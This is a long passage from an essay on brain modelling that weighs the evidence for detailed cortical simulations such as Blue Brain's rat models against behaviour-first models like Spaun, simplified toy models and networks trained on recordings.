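Degeneracy seems to support a more sweeping claim, that nobody can validate a detailed model of a mammalian circuit until neuroscientists understand simpler systems. The argument would be that a detailed model has far more parameters than anyone has measured, and many settings of them fit any given recording. Nobody can record or perturb a mammal's brain thoroughly enough to choose between those settings. On this view, a good match between the model and the data is therefore worthless, and modellers should wait.

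The premises are close to true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a test can rule out many models without singling one out. Suppose that exactly one of the 20,250,000 lobster circuits is correct. Checking the order of firing would reduce the candidates to 4,047,375, and checking the 15 features would reduce them to 452,516, or about one in 45. Four more tests that each kept only one in 45 would be enough to find the correct circuit if the tests were independent. Real tests overlap, so it would probably take more. A modeller who stops at 452,516 has ruled out nearly 98 per cent of the possibilities, but has no good reason to claim that any one survivor is the real circuit.

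Modellers may not need to find the one correct setting, because they can look for conclusions that hold for every setting that fits the data. *ApproxBrain* (2026) proposes this for studies of which neurons are sufficient for a task. The chosen neurons would have to do the task under the worst of the parameter settings that fit the data, as well as under the best fit. With neurons A and B, "silencing A lowers the output" is true for both pairs of weights, but "A matters more than B" is true for only one, so the modeller should not claim that A matters more.

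Miłkowski argues that a model is practically impossible to test unless the modeller specifies which phenomenon it is supposed to explain. One of his examples is Spaun, whose makers emphasise how flexibly it switches between its eight tasks. People find some switches harder than others, depending on how strongly the previous task engaged them, and Spaun does not reproduce this. Whether that counts against Spaun depends on what it is a model of, which its makers left vague.

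A model also becomes untestable if its makers recalibrate it after every failed prediction and never hold back data for testing. A worm model with either fault would be no easier to test than a rat model.

Brain size matters when rival settings of a model differ only under perturbations that nobody can carry out, or in neurons that nobody can record. Both problems are worse in a mouse than in a worm, so the same kind of test is usually weaker in a mammal.

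A small animal also lets researchers test methods, such as a rule for estimating a synapse's strength from its anatomy, because they have a better chance of measuring the right answer. Other researchers have tested methods of analysing brain data on a microprocessor for much the same reason. Such tests matter for models like Blue Brain's, whose builders used rules to fit parameters that nobody had measured. Unless someone has checked these rules independently, a good match between the model and a rat's brain is weak evidence that the parameters are right. A bad match is still informative, but with so many parameters it can be hard to tell which one is wrong.

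## Building detailed cortical circuits first: the Blue Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to reconstruct mammalian brain tissue on a supercomputer, neuron by neuron. The group's first cortex model came out in 2015 and has about 31,000 neurons. Its successor came out in January 2026 and has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. Both represent a roughly two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

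### The argument for starting with detail

Markram and his colleagues think researchers can build such models now, without waiting for a working model of a worm. Their case rests on four premises:

- Experimenters can measure the parts of a cortical circuit, including the shapes of its neurons, their electrical behaviour and the strength of their synapses.
- A circuit made of correct parts, correctly assembled, will behave correctly.
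- Modellers can fill gaps in the data with rules inferred from the data they have.
- Modellers can correct the model as new data arrive, so they lose little by starting early.

Experimenters can measure many parts of a cortical circuit, but the work is slow. For *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram, Muller and colleagues recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat cortex. Only 2,052 stained clearly enough to classify by shape, and the researchers could reconstruct only 1,009 in three dimensions.

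The researchers could not measure all the connections between these cells, so they inferred them. Anatomists know roughly how densely axons carry the small swellings where synapses can form, and how many synapses usually link a connected pair of neurons. The researchers packed their reconstructed neurons into a block of virtual tissue, found where branches came close together, and kept only as many synapses as were consistent with those figures. The resulting circuit had about 8 million connections and 37 million synapses in less than a third of a cubic millimetre, but none of the connections had been traced in a real brain.

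Showing that correct parts make a correct circuit is harder. Most of the simulated lobster circuits described earlier failed even though every cell in them had passed its own test. Those circuits had arbitrary synapse strengths, though, while Blue Brain's come from measurements. How much this difference matters depends on how the researchers handled the things they couldn't measure.

### How the researchers built the 2026 model

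Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, began with a digital atlas of eight neighbouring areas of rat cortex. They sorted 1,017 reconstructed neurons into 60 types by shape. They then filled the atlas with copies and variants of these neurons, matching the density of each type in each of the six layers, and oriented each one toward the brain's surface.

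Most of the neuron shapes came from slices, where the blade had cut off some of the branches. An algorithm repaired them, but the axons are unreliable beyond about a millimetre from the cell body. Only 58 of the neurons were stained in living animals. As a check, the researchers calculated how much space the branches fill. Dendrites took up 23 to 47 per cent of the modelled tissue, depending on depth, and anatomists have measured 26 to 46 per cent. Axons took up only 2 to 11 per cent, compared with a measured 17 to 24. The researchers attributed this shortfall to the many axons that enter from brain regions outside the model.

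The researchers used the overlap method to place 9.1 billion synapses between nearby neurons. They added another 4.1 billion for longer connections, using data on which areas and layers connect to each other.

Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, then gave the neurons their electrical properties. They used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the density of ion channels in the cell body, the start of the axon and the dendrites until a model neuron responded to injected current like a real neuron of its type in a brain slice. They did this for some of the neurons, copied the densities to others of the same electrical type, and discarded the copies whose responses differed too much from the recordings.

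For the synapses, the researchers used experiments in which someone makes one neuron in a slice spike and measures the voltage change in another. They repeated each experiment in the model, on 50 pairs of neurons with 35 trials each, and adjusted the synapses until the average response and its variability matched. Across 27 kinds of connection, the sizes of the model's responses and the measured responses had a correlation of 0.99. This mostly shows that the fitting worked, because such measurements are so scarce that the researchers used the same ones for fitting and for checking. Sixty types of neuron could form 3,600 kinds of connection (60 × 60), although many of these never occur. Where nobody had a measurement, the researchers used an average from similar connections, which carries the risks of averaging described earlier.

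The first simulations produced no activity at all, because cortical neurons get much of their input from elsewhere in the brain. Isbister and colleagues estimated that the full model lacked about twice as many synapses as it contained. They replaced the missing input with noise, which they injected into each cell body as a fluctuating conductance, g:

dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √(2σ²/τ) χ(t)

Conductance measures how easily current flows into the cell, so a higher g pushes the neuron closer to firing. The first term pulls g back towards its average, g₀, much as the leak in the integrate-and-fire neuron pulls the voltage back to rest. The random term χ(t) keeps pushing g away from that average, and σ sets the typical size of the fluctuations. Each neuron's noise is independent of its neighbours'. The researchers set g₀ as a percentage of the cell's conductance at rest. For example, if g₀ is 20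 per cent of the resting conductance and σ is 0.4 times g₀, the extra conductance mostly stays between 12 and 28 per cent of the resting conductance.

### Why only 10 parameters were free

If the excitatory neurons in one layer of a model fire at half the rate seen in living rats, the modeller could strengthen the synapses between them, make the cells more excitable or increase the input from outside. Any of these changes might produce the right rate, so the modeller would learn little from the match.

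Isbister and colleagues limited this freedom with a rule they call compartmentalization. Once they have set a parameter at one level, they do not change it at a higher one. For instance, they fit a synapse's strength to recordings from pairs of neurons and do not adjust it when the whole network fires too much or too little. They reason that a connection modelled correctly between two cells should also be correct when those cells are part of a network.

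When the researchers came to the behaviour of the whole network, they had only 10 free parameters left. Nine set the average noise for nine groups of neurons: the inhibitory neurons of layer 1, and the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of layers 2/3 (which the model treats as one), 4, 5 and 6. The tenth set the size of the noise's fluctuations relative to its average. The researchers adjusted the nine averages until each group fired at a chosen fraction of the rate recorded in living rats. They tried fractions from 10 to 100 per cent, because electrodes pick up active neurons more easily than quiet ones, so the recorded average is too high.

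The number 10 counts only the parameters the researchers could still change at the last step. They had already fitted far more to recordings from slices. They also tried several values for the calcium concentration in the fluid around the neurons, which affects how reliably synapses work. They departed from the rule at least once, for the connection to excitatory neurons in layer 5 from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. They had no measurement of this connection and would normally have averaged two similar ones, but they used the stronger of the two because of the firing rates that resulted.

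Still, the rule is valuable. In a comparable model of the mouse's visual cortex, the Allen Institute's researchers adjusted the strengths of connections within the network to match recorded firing rates. These adjustments could mask errors in the cells or wiring. In the Blue Brain model, only the noise could mask such errors, and its role can be checked separately. If the noise stands in for missing synapses, the groups that lack the most synapses should need the most noise. Isbister and colleagues found a strong correlation between the number of missing synapses and the amount of noise needed.

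### Testing the model

The model was calibrated to match the average firing rate of each group of neurons. The spread of rates within each group is better evidence for the model, because the calibration did not target it. As in living animals, most model neurons fired less than once a second, while a few fired much more.

Isbister and colleagues then simulated the flick of a whisker by making 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the thalamic fibres to one small column of cortex fire, using timing recorded in living rats. They tried 72 combinations of this percentage, the calcium concentration, the relative size of the noise and the target firing rates, set as a fraction of the recorded rates. In 21 combinations, the layers responded after roughly the right delays and their activity faded at roughly the right speed. In all 21, the neurons fired well below the recorded rates, and the best settings were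 between 10 and 50 per cent of those rates. Other researchers had already estimated that true rates are 10 to 30 per cent of those measured with electrodes, so the two estimates support each other.

The researchers recreated five published experiments. They used two of them, the whisker flick in anaesthetised rats and a similar test in awake mice, to help choose the settings, so these two count as calibration. They then fixed one combination of settings and recreated the other three experiments.

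In one of these, experimenters had used light to silence the main excitatory cells of layer 4 in living mice while a whisker moved, and the response in layers 2 and 3 shrank. The model's response shrank too. The researchers then cut only the direct connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 in the model and left the layer 4 cells active, which nobody can do in an animal. The result was almost the same, so the model predicts that layer 4 acts on these layers directly and not through inhibitory cells in between. It also predicts that layer 5 contributes much less than layer 4, which experimenters may be able to test once they have mice in which they can silence layer 5 separately.

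Isbister and colleagues also simulated an experiment on the mouse's visual cortex, in which mice saw striped patterns of varying contrast while researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons containing the protein parvalbumin. They fed similar patterns into their model of touch cortex through the thalamic fibres. Activating these neurons changed the model's responses to contrast much as it had in the mice. However, a second class of inhibitory neuron, which contains somatostatin, responded reliably to contrast in the mice but not in the model.

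The last experiment is harder to count as a success. In slices, experimenters stimulated 10 excitatory neurons and could read the signal from nearby inhibitory neurons. The model gave almost no readable signal with 10 neurons and a clear one with 1,000. The researchers had expected this difference because they simulated a living brain, where synapses are less reliable and background activity is higher. They may well be right, but since they expected different results, a mismatch with the slices could hardly have counted against the model.

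Isbister and colleagues list other problems. The model's layer 4 inhibitory neurons responded too late to the whisker flick. The relative timing of different inhibitory types was also wrong in places, perhaps because thalamic fibres in the model connect equally to any dendrite within reach. The model has no gap junctions or glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). It combines data from mice and rats, from young animals and adults, and from different areas of the cortex. The researchers defend this by pointing out that all 19 data-driven models of rodent circuits in a recent review mixed their data in some way.

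The model also behaved differently at full size. The researchers calibrated it on a block of seven columns, with about 210,000 neurons, or 5 per cent of the total. When they applied the same settings to all 4.2 million neurons, longer connections between areas gave the average neuron 45 per cent more synapses. The full network was stable when the target firing rates were 25 per cent of recorded rates or less. At 30 per cent, the setting they had used for the three experiments, the whole network fired in synchronised bursts. The evidence from those experiments therefore applies more to small parts of the model than to the whole.

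### Rewiring the model

The overlap method assumes that neurons connect wherever their branches meet, within certain limits. Reimann and colleagues checked this against an electron microscope map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The method predicted well which parts of other cells the somatostatin neurons connect to, and there was no sign that excitatory neurons needed extra rules. But it failed to predict that parvalbumin neurons tend to connect close to the cell body of their targets, and that another inhibitory type tends to connect to other inhibitory neurons.

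The researchers then built a second version of the wiring that included these preferences, and had to recalibrate the synapses and the noise. In this version, inhibitory neurons inhibited each other more strongly. The response to a whisker flick grew in layers 2 and 3, shrank slightly in layers 5 and 6, and arrived later in every layer. This is mixed evidence for the argument from detail. The original model had passed its other tests despite using a gap-filling rule that was wrong for two important types of cell. But the researchers found the error and corrected it, as they had said early models would allow.

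A correction does not always make the model match real brains better. Tharayil, Isbister and colleagues (2025), in *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, placed the seven-column block inside a model of a rat's head and calculated the electrical signal that electrodes on the skull would record. In young rats, a whisker flick produces a positive wave and then a negative one. Nobody had calibrated the model on this signal, so it was a fair test.

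Both versions produced the two waves. In the original, their relative heights matched recordings from rats aged 16 days, but the negative wave lasted about three times too long. Rewiring shortened the negative wave from 28 to 21 milliseconds but made it much too tall. Tharayil and colleagues judged that the original fitted better overall, which surprised them. They suggest that the electron microscope map may not suit the model, because the map came from an adult animal and the model represents a young one.

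The signal was also roughly 10,000 times weaker than in the comparison rats, at 0.1 microvolts against as much as 750. Part of the gap may come from simulating only a small patch of cortex and a single whisker. Published measurements from rats also vary, from 40 to 750 microvolts.

After the researchers scaled the firing of both versions to the same peak, each closely matched recordings from living rats, so firing alone could not show which wiring was better. But the signal at the skull differed between the two versions, mostly because of where the inhibitory synapses sit on the large excitatory cells of layer 5.

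### How much of the detail matters?

Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute wrote a commentary on the 2015 model in the journal that published it. They proposed a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers. In their version, a trained observer tries to tell recordings of real tissue from recordings of simulated tissue. Modellers should add a mechanism only if the observer can notice the difference it makes. Bownds (2015), in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?*, quotes them asking whether the model could do without active dendrites, which can produce their own local spikes. They also pointed out that the model describes ion channels with smooth equations, although real channels open and close at random. If nobody can tell the difference from the firing, individual channels don't matter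 for explaining it.

Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, draws the stronger conclusion from their commentary that much of the model's fine detail is probably irrelevant to some of its key predictions. The overall excitability of the 2015 circuit, for instance, depended heavily on simple equations for how synapses release neurotransmitter. Members of Markram's own group provided some support for this view in 2016, when they replaced the model's cells with point neurons and found that the simplified circuit agreed well with the detailed one in most of their tests.

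The EEG study suggests a partial answer. An observer would have had trouble telling the two wirings apart from the firing alone, but not from the EEG. A point neuron cannot produce an EEG signal by itself, because that requires current to enter one part of the cell and leave another. So how much detail a model needs depends on what the modeller wants to predict. This supports Koch and Buice's method, and it also shows that detailed models have uses that simple ones lack. Frégnac criticises the game itself on related grounds, arguing that different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes, so an observer who looks only at spikes can be fooled.

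Frégnac also doubts that lifelike activity in the model is good evidence that the model is right. Blue Brain researchers had pointed to waves that travel across the simulated tissue, like waves in living cortex. He replies that similar waves had appeared in far simpler large-scale models. Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, agrees on this point, although he defends detailed modelling in general. He says most theorists can predict such waves with pen and paper from how a network is connected. If so, the waves are weak evidence that the model's details are right.

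Jirsa led part of the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that Markram helped to found, so he has some stake in the argument. Degeneracy does not trouble him much, because he thinks a good model should have many working settings, as real brains do, and that their robustness to injury depends on it. He also rejects the demand that modellers prove their models by reproducing behaviour, because neuroscientists do not yet have a good enough account of behaviour to test models against, except perhaps in simple invertebrates. But this exception supports starting with the worm, where such an account may exist.

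Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, defends building from the bottom up by comparing it to physics, where researchers explain liquids and gases from the interactions of molecules. He argues that networks of simplified neurons have already explained features of decision-making, illusions and states such as sleep, in answer to critics who had compared the brain to a watch that nobody can rebuild without all its parts. This is a good defence of bottom-up modelling, but his successful examples used simple neurons. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that a formula describing what a neuron responds to offers little insight into how the network produces that response. Their argument calls for models of connected neurons, but those could still be point neurons.

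### Slice data and predicted data

Frégnac also objects to the evidence that goes into the models. Much of it comes from slices of rat or mouse brain at room temperature, cut off from the rest of the brain and any behaviour. The Blue Brain researchers correct their synapse measurements for temperature and for the solution that surrounds the slice. They also replaced the slice's background with conditions closer to those in a living brain, so they expected the last of their three experiments to come out differently. These corrections are sensible, but they add more assumptions between the measurement and the model.

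In a later article, *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) worries about modellers treating simulated results as data. Some values in the resulting database come from experiments, some from a model's predictions, and some from predictions based on those predictions. He thinks the database may describe the model and not the brain. The rules for filling gaps carry this risk, since the overlap method supplied billions of synapses and some of its assumptions were wrong. Isbister and colleagues reduce the risk by listing each quantitative prediction with a way to test it in a living animal, though experimenters still have to do the tests. They also list their assumptions and have published the model and the software for changing it.

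Bownds, a biologist, objects that the 2015 reconstruction is static, while real axons, dendrites and synapses grow and retract all the time. The objection is only partly fair, because synapses in the model do strengthen or weaken briefly after repeated spikes, and Blue Brain researchers have since used the 2026 model to study longer-lasting changes of the kind involved in learning. But the model neurons do not grow new branches.

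### The Human Brain Project

Markram's public promises made the scientific dispute worse. In a 2009 talk he said his group could build a digital human brain within 10 years. In 2011 he described a more modest aim, saying he was building a facility for making brain models and not just one model. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade and Markram as one of its three directors. Many people still thought the project was supposed to simulate a human brain.

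In March 2014 the directors removed the part of the project that studied cognition, such as perception and decision-making, against the wishes of nearly half its members. Hundreds of neuroscientists then signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising the project's narrow focus and its management. The Commission arranged mediation. The project replaced its three directors with a larger board, restored cognitive research through an open competition, and in practice separated from Blue Brain.

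Destexhe, a founding member, says that detailed simulation was only about a tenth of the project and that much of the criticism was personal. By his figure, the billion euros did not all go into detailed brain models, which matters for judging the approach. After Markram left the leadership, the project gave up simulating the human brain cell by cell. It concentrated on brain atlases, shared computing and population models, which describe the average activity of a patch of tissue in a few equations. One clinical trial uses personalised population models to plan epilepsy surgery.

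The project ended in 2023. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, an account by its members, credits it with new findings on learning, vision, sleep and language. Frégnac acknowledges that it produced some 3,000 publications and reports but finds the results disappointing for the money. At the end, its researchers wrote that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable" nor of clear practical use. Their conclusion counts strongly against Markram's original promise, but much less against a detailed model of a piece of cortex, which Blue Brain went on to build.

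### Simulations that mainly show scale

Other groups have built larger models than Blue Brain's and tested them less. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and in Japan simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the supercomputer Fugaku. Their model has about 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses, roughly twice as many of each as the rat model. Fugaku took around half a minute to compute one second of activity. The team presented the work at a supercomputing conference, and the main results were about speed. They showed that the software can run a model of this size, a capability modellers will need.

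People have simulated networks as large as a human brain for much longer, using simpler neurons. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 100 billion of them. It took 50 days to compute one second of activity, and the network produced rhythms like the alpha and gamma waves seen in human brains. But these rhythms are a weak test, for the same reason as the travelling waves in the rat model.

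A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has made a more serious attempt to match a particular person. Its largest model has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The researchers took the wiring between regions from a volunteer's brain scans and adjusted the model until its simulated blood-flow signals resembled the volunteer's, at rest and during tasks. Much of this agreement comes from the adjustment. Each point in a blood-flow scan also combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so very different circuits could produce the same scan.

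## Starting from behaviour and simplified models

Blue Brain's researchers could compare their model with recordings from rats but not with rats' behaviour, because the model has no body and performs no task. Chris Eliasmith, who builds brain models at the University of Waterloo in Canada, considers this a serious gap. He complains in *Building a Behaving Brain* that the big simulations of the time did not remember, see, move or learn, which made it hard to judge them by what is arguably the brain's purpose.

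Eliasmith (2014), in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, adds a practical reason to start from behaviour. Much of what scientists know about brains comes from behaviour, such as how long people take to answer and which mistakes they make. Recordings of single neurons are often unavailable in humans, so behaviour may be most of the evidence. A model that only produces spikes cannot be compared with behavioural data.

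One can accept this point about evidence without agreeing that the brain has a single purpose. A model without behaviour can still be tested, as Isbister and colleagues tested theirs against experiments with whiskers and light, but it misses a large class of tests.

Eliasmith also favours starting with simple model neurons and making them more complex only when the simple ones fail (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith*, 2019). Koch and Buice recommended a similar approach to the Blue Brain Project.

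### Spaun

Spaun, the main product of this approach, has 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons, which represent about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that neuroscientists distinguish in the brain. It receives images of 28 by 28 pixels through one fixed eye and responds by drawing with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia (Eliasmith, 2012, *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*).

The experimenter chooses one of eight tasks by showing Spaun the letter A and a digit. After "A3", for example, Spaun has to remember a list of digits and write it out when a question mark appears. After "A7" it has to complete a pattern such as 1 2 3, 5 6 7, 3 4 ?. The other tasks are copying a handwritten digit, recognising one, counting on from a number, answering questions about a list, working out a rule from examples, and learning which of three choices gives the most reward. The same model does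 all eight in any order.

In the list task, Spaun's visual system compresses the 784 pixel values of each image into 50 numbers, and another part turns these into a pattern that stands for the digit. To remember a 3 followed by a 2, the model stores:

memory = P₁ ⊗ THREE + P₂ ⊗ TWO

P₁ and P₂ stand for the first and second positions in the list, and ⊗ is circular convolution, which combines two lists of numbers into one of the same length. Given the memory and P₁, the model can recover an approximate version of THREE. Spaun stores all the items in one list of numbers, so they interfere with each other, and it makes more mistakes when there are more items to remember. A part modelled on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, switches the model from storing to recalling.

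Parts of Spaun are less brain-like than this suggests. Only the last of its four visual stages uses spiking neurons. The computer calculates the first three directly, because the group did not have the computing power for another 250,000 neurons. Even so, one second of Spaun's activity took about two and a half hours to simulate.

### The Neural Engineering Framework

Eliasmith's group calculated most of Spaun's connections with the Neural Engineering Framework, a method that the supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain* describes in three steps.

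First, a group of neurons encodes a value x, which can be a single number or a list of numbers. Neuron i fires at the rate:

aᵢ(x) = G[αᵢ(eᵢ · x) + Jᵢ]

Here eᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction, the kind of value that makes it fire most. The gain αᵢ sets how strongly it responds, Jᵢ is a constant background current, and G turns the total current into spikes.

Next, the modeller finds a weight dᵢ for each neuron, called a decoder, so that a weighted sum of the firing rates gives back the value:

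x̂ = Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ

The program chooses the decoders that make the estimate x̂ as close as possible to x on average over the whole range of values. To compute a function f(x), it chooses decoders that make the sum close to f(x) instead.

Finally, the modeller combines one group's decoders with the next group's preferred directions and gains to get the strength of each synapse, from neuron i to neuron j:

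ωᵢⱼ = αⱼ(eⱼ · dᵢ)

Suppose two neurons represent a number x between −1 and 1. One fires at 50 + 50x spikes a second and the other at 50 − 50x, so if x is 0.4, they fire at 70 and 30. Multiplying these rates by decoders of 0.01 and −0.01 and adding the results gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Now let a neuron in the next group have a gain of 50, a preferred direction of +1 and a background current worth 50 spikes a second. Multiplying the decoders by the gain and direction gives synapse strengths of 0.5 and −0.5. The synapses deliver 35 − 15 = 20, so the neuron fires at 70, the same rate as the first neuron in the previous group. If the modeller doubles both strengths, the second group represents 2x. These two neurons could not compute x², because both their rates change linearly with x. The method usually needs many neurons with different gains and thresholds.

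The framework can produce connections for a wide range of functions, and the modeller picks the function. Eliasmith's group acknowledge in the supplement that the framework does not determine which functions the brain computes, so Spaun's organisation is a separate hypothesis. Spaun's ability to do its tasks is weak evidence for that hypothesis, because the group chose the connections to make it do them. Its mistakes, timing and firing patterns are better evidence, because nobody specified them directly.

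### Comparing Spaun with people and animals

| Measure | Spaun | People |
|---|---|---|
| New handwritten digits recognised | 94% | About 98% |
| Patterns completed, as in Raven's intelligence test | 75%, or 88% after adjustment | 89% |
| Time per step when counting silently | 419 milliseconds | 344 milliseconds, give or take 135 |

The adjustment in the second row is generous. People taking Raven's test choose from eight answers, whereas Spaun has to produce its own. The group assumed that whenever Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed the eight answers to two and then guessed, which adds half of the missing 25 points to its score. Guessing among all eight would have given it 78 per cent. The human figure for digits is only a rough guide, because it comes from a report on a different collection of handwriting.

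In the list task, Spaun, like people, remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Of 22 average scores from a human experiment, 17 fell within the 95 per cent interval of 40 simulated individuals. This test is not wholly independent, because the group had used other human memory experiments to set the rate at which Spaun's memory fades, though those experiments were not among its eight tasks. When Spaun counts, its response times become more variable as the count gets longer, as people's do, although no one added noise to the model.

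Spaun's timing depends largely on four values, which specify how long the effect of each type of neurotransmitter receptor lasts. The group took these values, which range from 8 to 50 milliseconds, from experiments and did not adjust them to fit behaviour. This constrains the model more than it may seem to, but it does not constrain the many connections that the framework calculated.

Spaun's neurons also resemble animals' in some ways. During a memory task, the rhythms in their firing changed much as they do in monkeys, and neurons in the model's basal ganglia behaved like those of rats choosing between rewards. But Spaun's spikes are too regular and often too frequent. The trained observer in Koch and Buice's imitation game could tell them from real recordings. Eliasmith's group says that more neurons would fix this, but that it lacked the computing power to simulate them.

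A model with both neurons and behaviour allows experiments that a purely psychological model does not. Eliasmith's laboratory later built a related model that takes the same Raven's test as people, and ran hundreds of versions of the model. Removing neurons, as ageing does, lowered the scores of the whole simulated population. Neuron loss could therefore cause the decline seen in older people, though the simulation does not establish that it does.

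Spaun cannot learn an entirely new task, control where it looks or process much besides the digits 0 to 9.

### Marder's case for simplicity

Marder, whose work on crabs helped show that different circuits can behave alike, objects to detailed models for another reason. In *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures*, a Nautilus article on the Human Brain Project, Marder argues that a model should simplify biology to reveal general principles and never try to copy all its complexity. *Understanding Brains* (Marder, 2015) explains that a model that tried to do so would be as hard to understand as the brain, and would also be wrong, because every added detail brings approximations and guesses.

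This is a good argument against adding detail for its own sake, but a model that is hard to understand can still be useful. Blue Brain's researchers used theirs for an experiment that nobody can do in a rat. Simplified models are also wrong, on purpose, so either kind should be judged by whether its errors affect the question the model is used to answer. Marder accepts this, and warns that a simplified model can be mathematically correct and still teach nothing about brains.

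Small models are also subject to degeneracy. In the early 1980s Judith Eisen and Marder found nine possible circuits that fitted their recordings from three types of lobster neuron. They identified the real one by using light to inactivate individual neurons and pairs. Decades later, in a model with only five neurons, Marder and colleagues found three entirely different mechanisms that changed the circuit's rhythm in almost the same way. Still, finding all three would have been much harder in a model of four million cells.

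Gerstner and colleagues describe the ideal as a "toy model", a set of equations so simple that theorists can work out its behaviour for every parameter setting, whereas a simulation can only sample some settings.

*Not playing around*, published in The Transmitter, argues that toy models may be all that neuroscience needs. Many laboratory tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two levers, are so simple that artificial neural networks with one to four units can solve them. Centaur, the model of human behaviour mentioned earlier, uses more than 70 billion parameters for experiments of this sort.

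Toy models are also useful for testing methods, because researchers know the right answer. One group used a network with a single hidden unit to show that silencing one part at a time gives a misleading picture. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to trigger a movement, silencing them one at a time has no effect, and an experimenter might conclude that neither matters. The group proposed silencing combinations of parts instead.

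The essay's author concedes that some things appear only in large networks, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects in networks that recognise images. But if four units can solve a task, it is not very impressive that Spaun can solve it with 2.5 million neurons. The case for Spaun has to rest on its doing eight tasks with one set of parts, and on the mistakes it makes.

### Networks trained to predict recordings

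Other researchers train artificial neural networks directly on recordings, which avoids having to choose a function. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, showed videos to mice while recording neurons in their visual cortex. They trained the shared core of a network on more than 900 minutes of data from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The network received the video along with the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed, and predicted the activity of each neuron.

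The researchers then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. They scored each prediction by its correlation with the recorded activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the noise in the recordings. Networks trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of data to score above 0.65 on new videos in every mouse, while those with the shared core needed less than 30.

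The core also helped with images unlike any in its training, including moving dots and drifting stripes. For the stripes, 16 minutes of ordinary video was enough to pass 0.55, compared with more than an hour without the core. The network's neurons preferred nearly the same angles as the real ones, with a typical difference of four degrees among strongly selective cells.

Although the network was trained without anatomical data, it also captured some information about anatomy. It describes each neuron's responses with 512 numbers, and from these a simple classifier correctly identified which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance.

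But the network's internal parts do not correspond to cells or synapses, so its accuracy does not show how the cortex produces the responses. It covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that watched a screen without a task. It would also need a separate perturbation test before anyone relied on it to predict the effect of silencing cells.

*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that networks can be made simpler, and so easier to understand, and still predict neurons' responses well. The team recorded 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, as six mice viewed tens of thousands of images. A network with four layers explained 73 per cent of the variation in responses that any model could explain, and one with two layers explained 71 per cent. A separate small network for each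 neuron also explained 71 per cent. In data from monkeys, the small networks explained 56 per cent, about as much as the larger ones.

Some neurons respond similarly to different pictures of one texture, such as two patches of the same surface. Du and colleagues could look inside these "minimodels" to see where this tolerance arises. Most of it appeared at the last step, which pools signals from across the image, and did not build up gradually as traditional accounts predict. A simplified model thus led to a specific idea about the cortex.

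The number of layers in a good model depends on the modeller's other choices. An earlier type of network, for example, needed more layers to reach its best score, mainly because it pooled over a smaller area. The number of layers in a model therefore does not establish that the mouse's cortex has two processing stages, and only experiments on the circuit can show which arrangement the animal uses.

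### Does a working model show how the brain works?

The same problem applies to top-down models in general, because many different circuits can carry out the same function. The modeller may also be wrong about the function. *System-level brain modeling* (2025), a methods paper from Lund University, warns that researchers who expect separate modules for memory, attention and movement tend to find them and then build them into their models. Even Marr, whose method started from the problem the brain has to solve, once proposed a model of depth vision that assumed every surface sits at a fixed angle to the eye. The paper recommends checking a model's structure against the brain, as well as checking the model's behaviour, and using one set of parameters for all the data.

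Eliasmith answers the worry about fitting by pointing out that Spaun uses the same parameters for all eight tasks, apart from changes the model makes by learning, so nobody can have tuned them to a single experiment. This makes overfitting less likely, but a differently organised model with its own fixed parameters could still do the same tasks equally well.

Miłkowski nevertheless rates Spaun above Blue Brain as an explanation, because Spaun has a stated target, rapid switching between tasks, even if its makers describe that target loosely. He sees Blue Brain more as a set of tools for building explanations than as an explanation itself. He wrote this in 2015, before the cortex models described above came out. He distinguishes explanations of how a brain could do something, how it plausibly does it given what is known, and how it actually does it. He thinks that computational neuroscience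 can hope only for plausible explanations for now, and that no data exist that could directly test Spaun's overall architecture.

*Why build a virtual brain?* (Colombo, 2016) argues that most large simulations reveal more about the computers that run them than about brains. That fits the simulations built mainly for scale, but it is too harsh a judgement of the 2026 rat model, which predicts how particular layers of cortex interact. Colombo calls Spaun a promising path. For Colombo, the hard part is finding general principles that would give artificial systems the flexibility of living ones, and more biological realism would not supply those principles.

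Individual parts of Spaun are easier to test than the whole. Its memory mixes all the items in a list, so as the list grows, the pattern of activity for the list should look less like the pattern for any one item in it. In rival models, each item has its own slot, so the similarity should stay constant. Experimenters could test these predictions by recording neurons in the prefrontal cortex while an animal remembers one item and then several.

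## The argument for starting with small nervous systems

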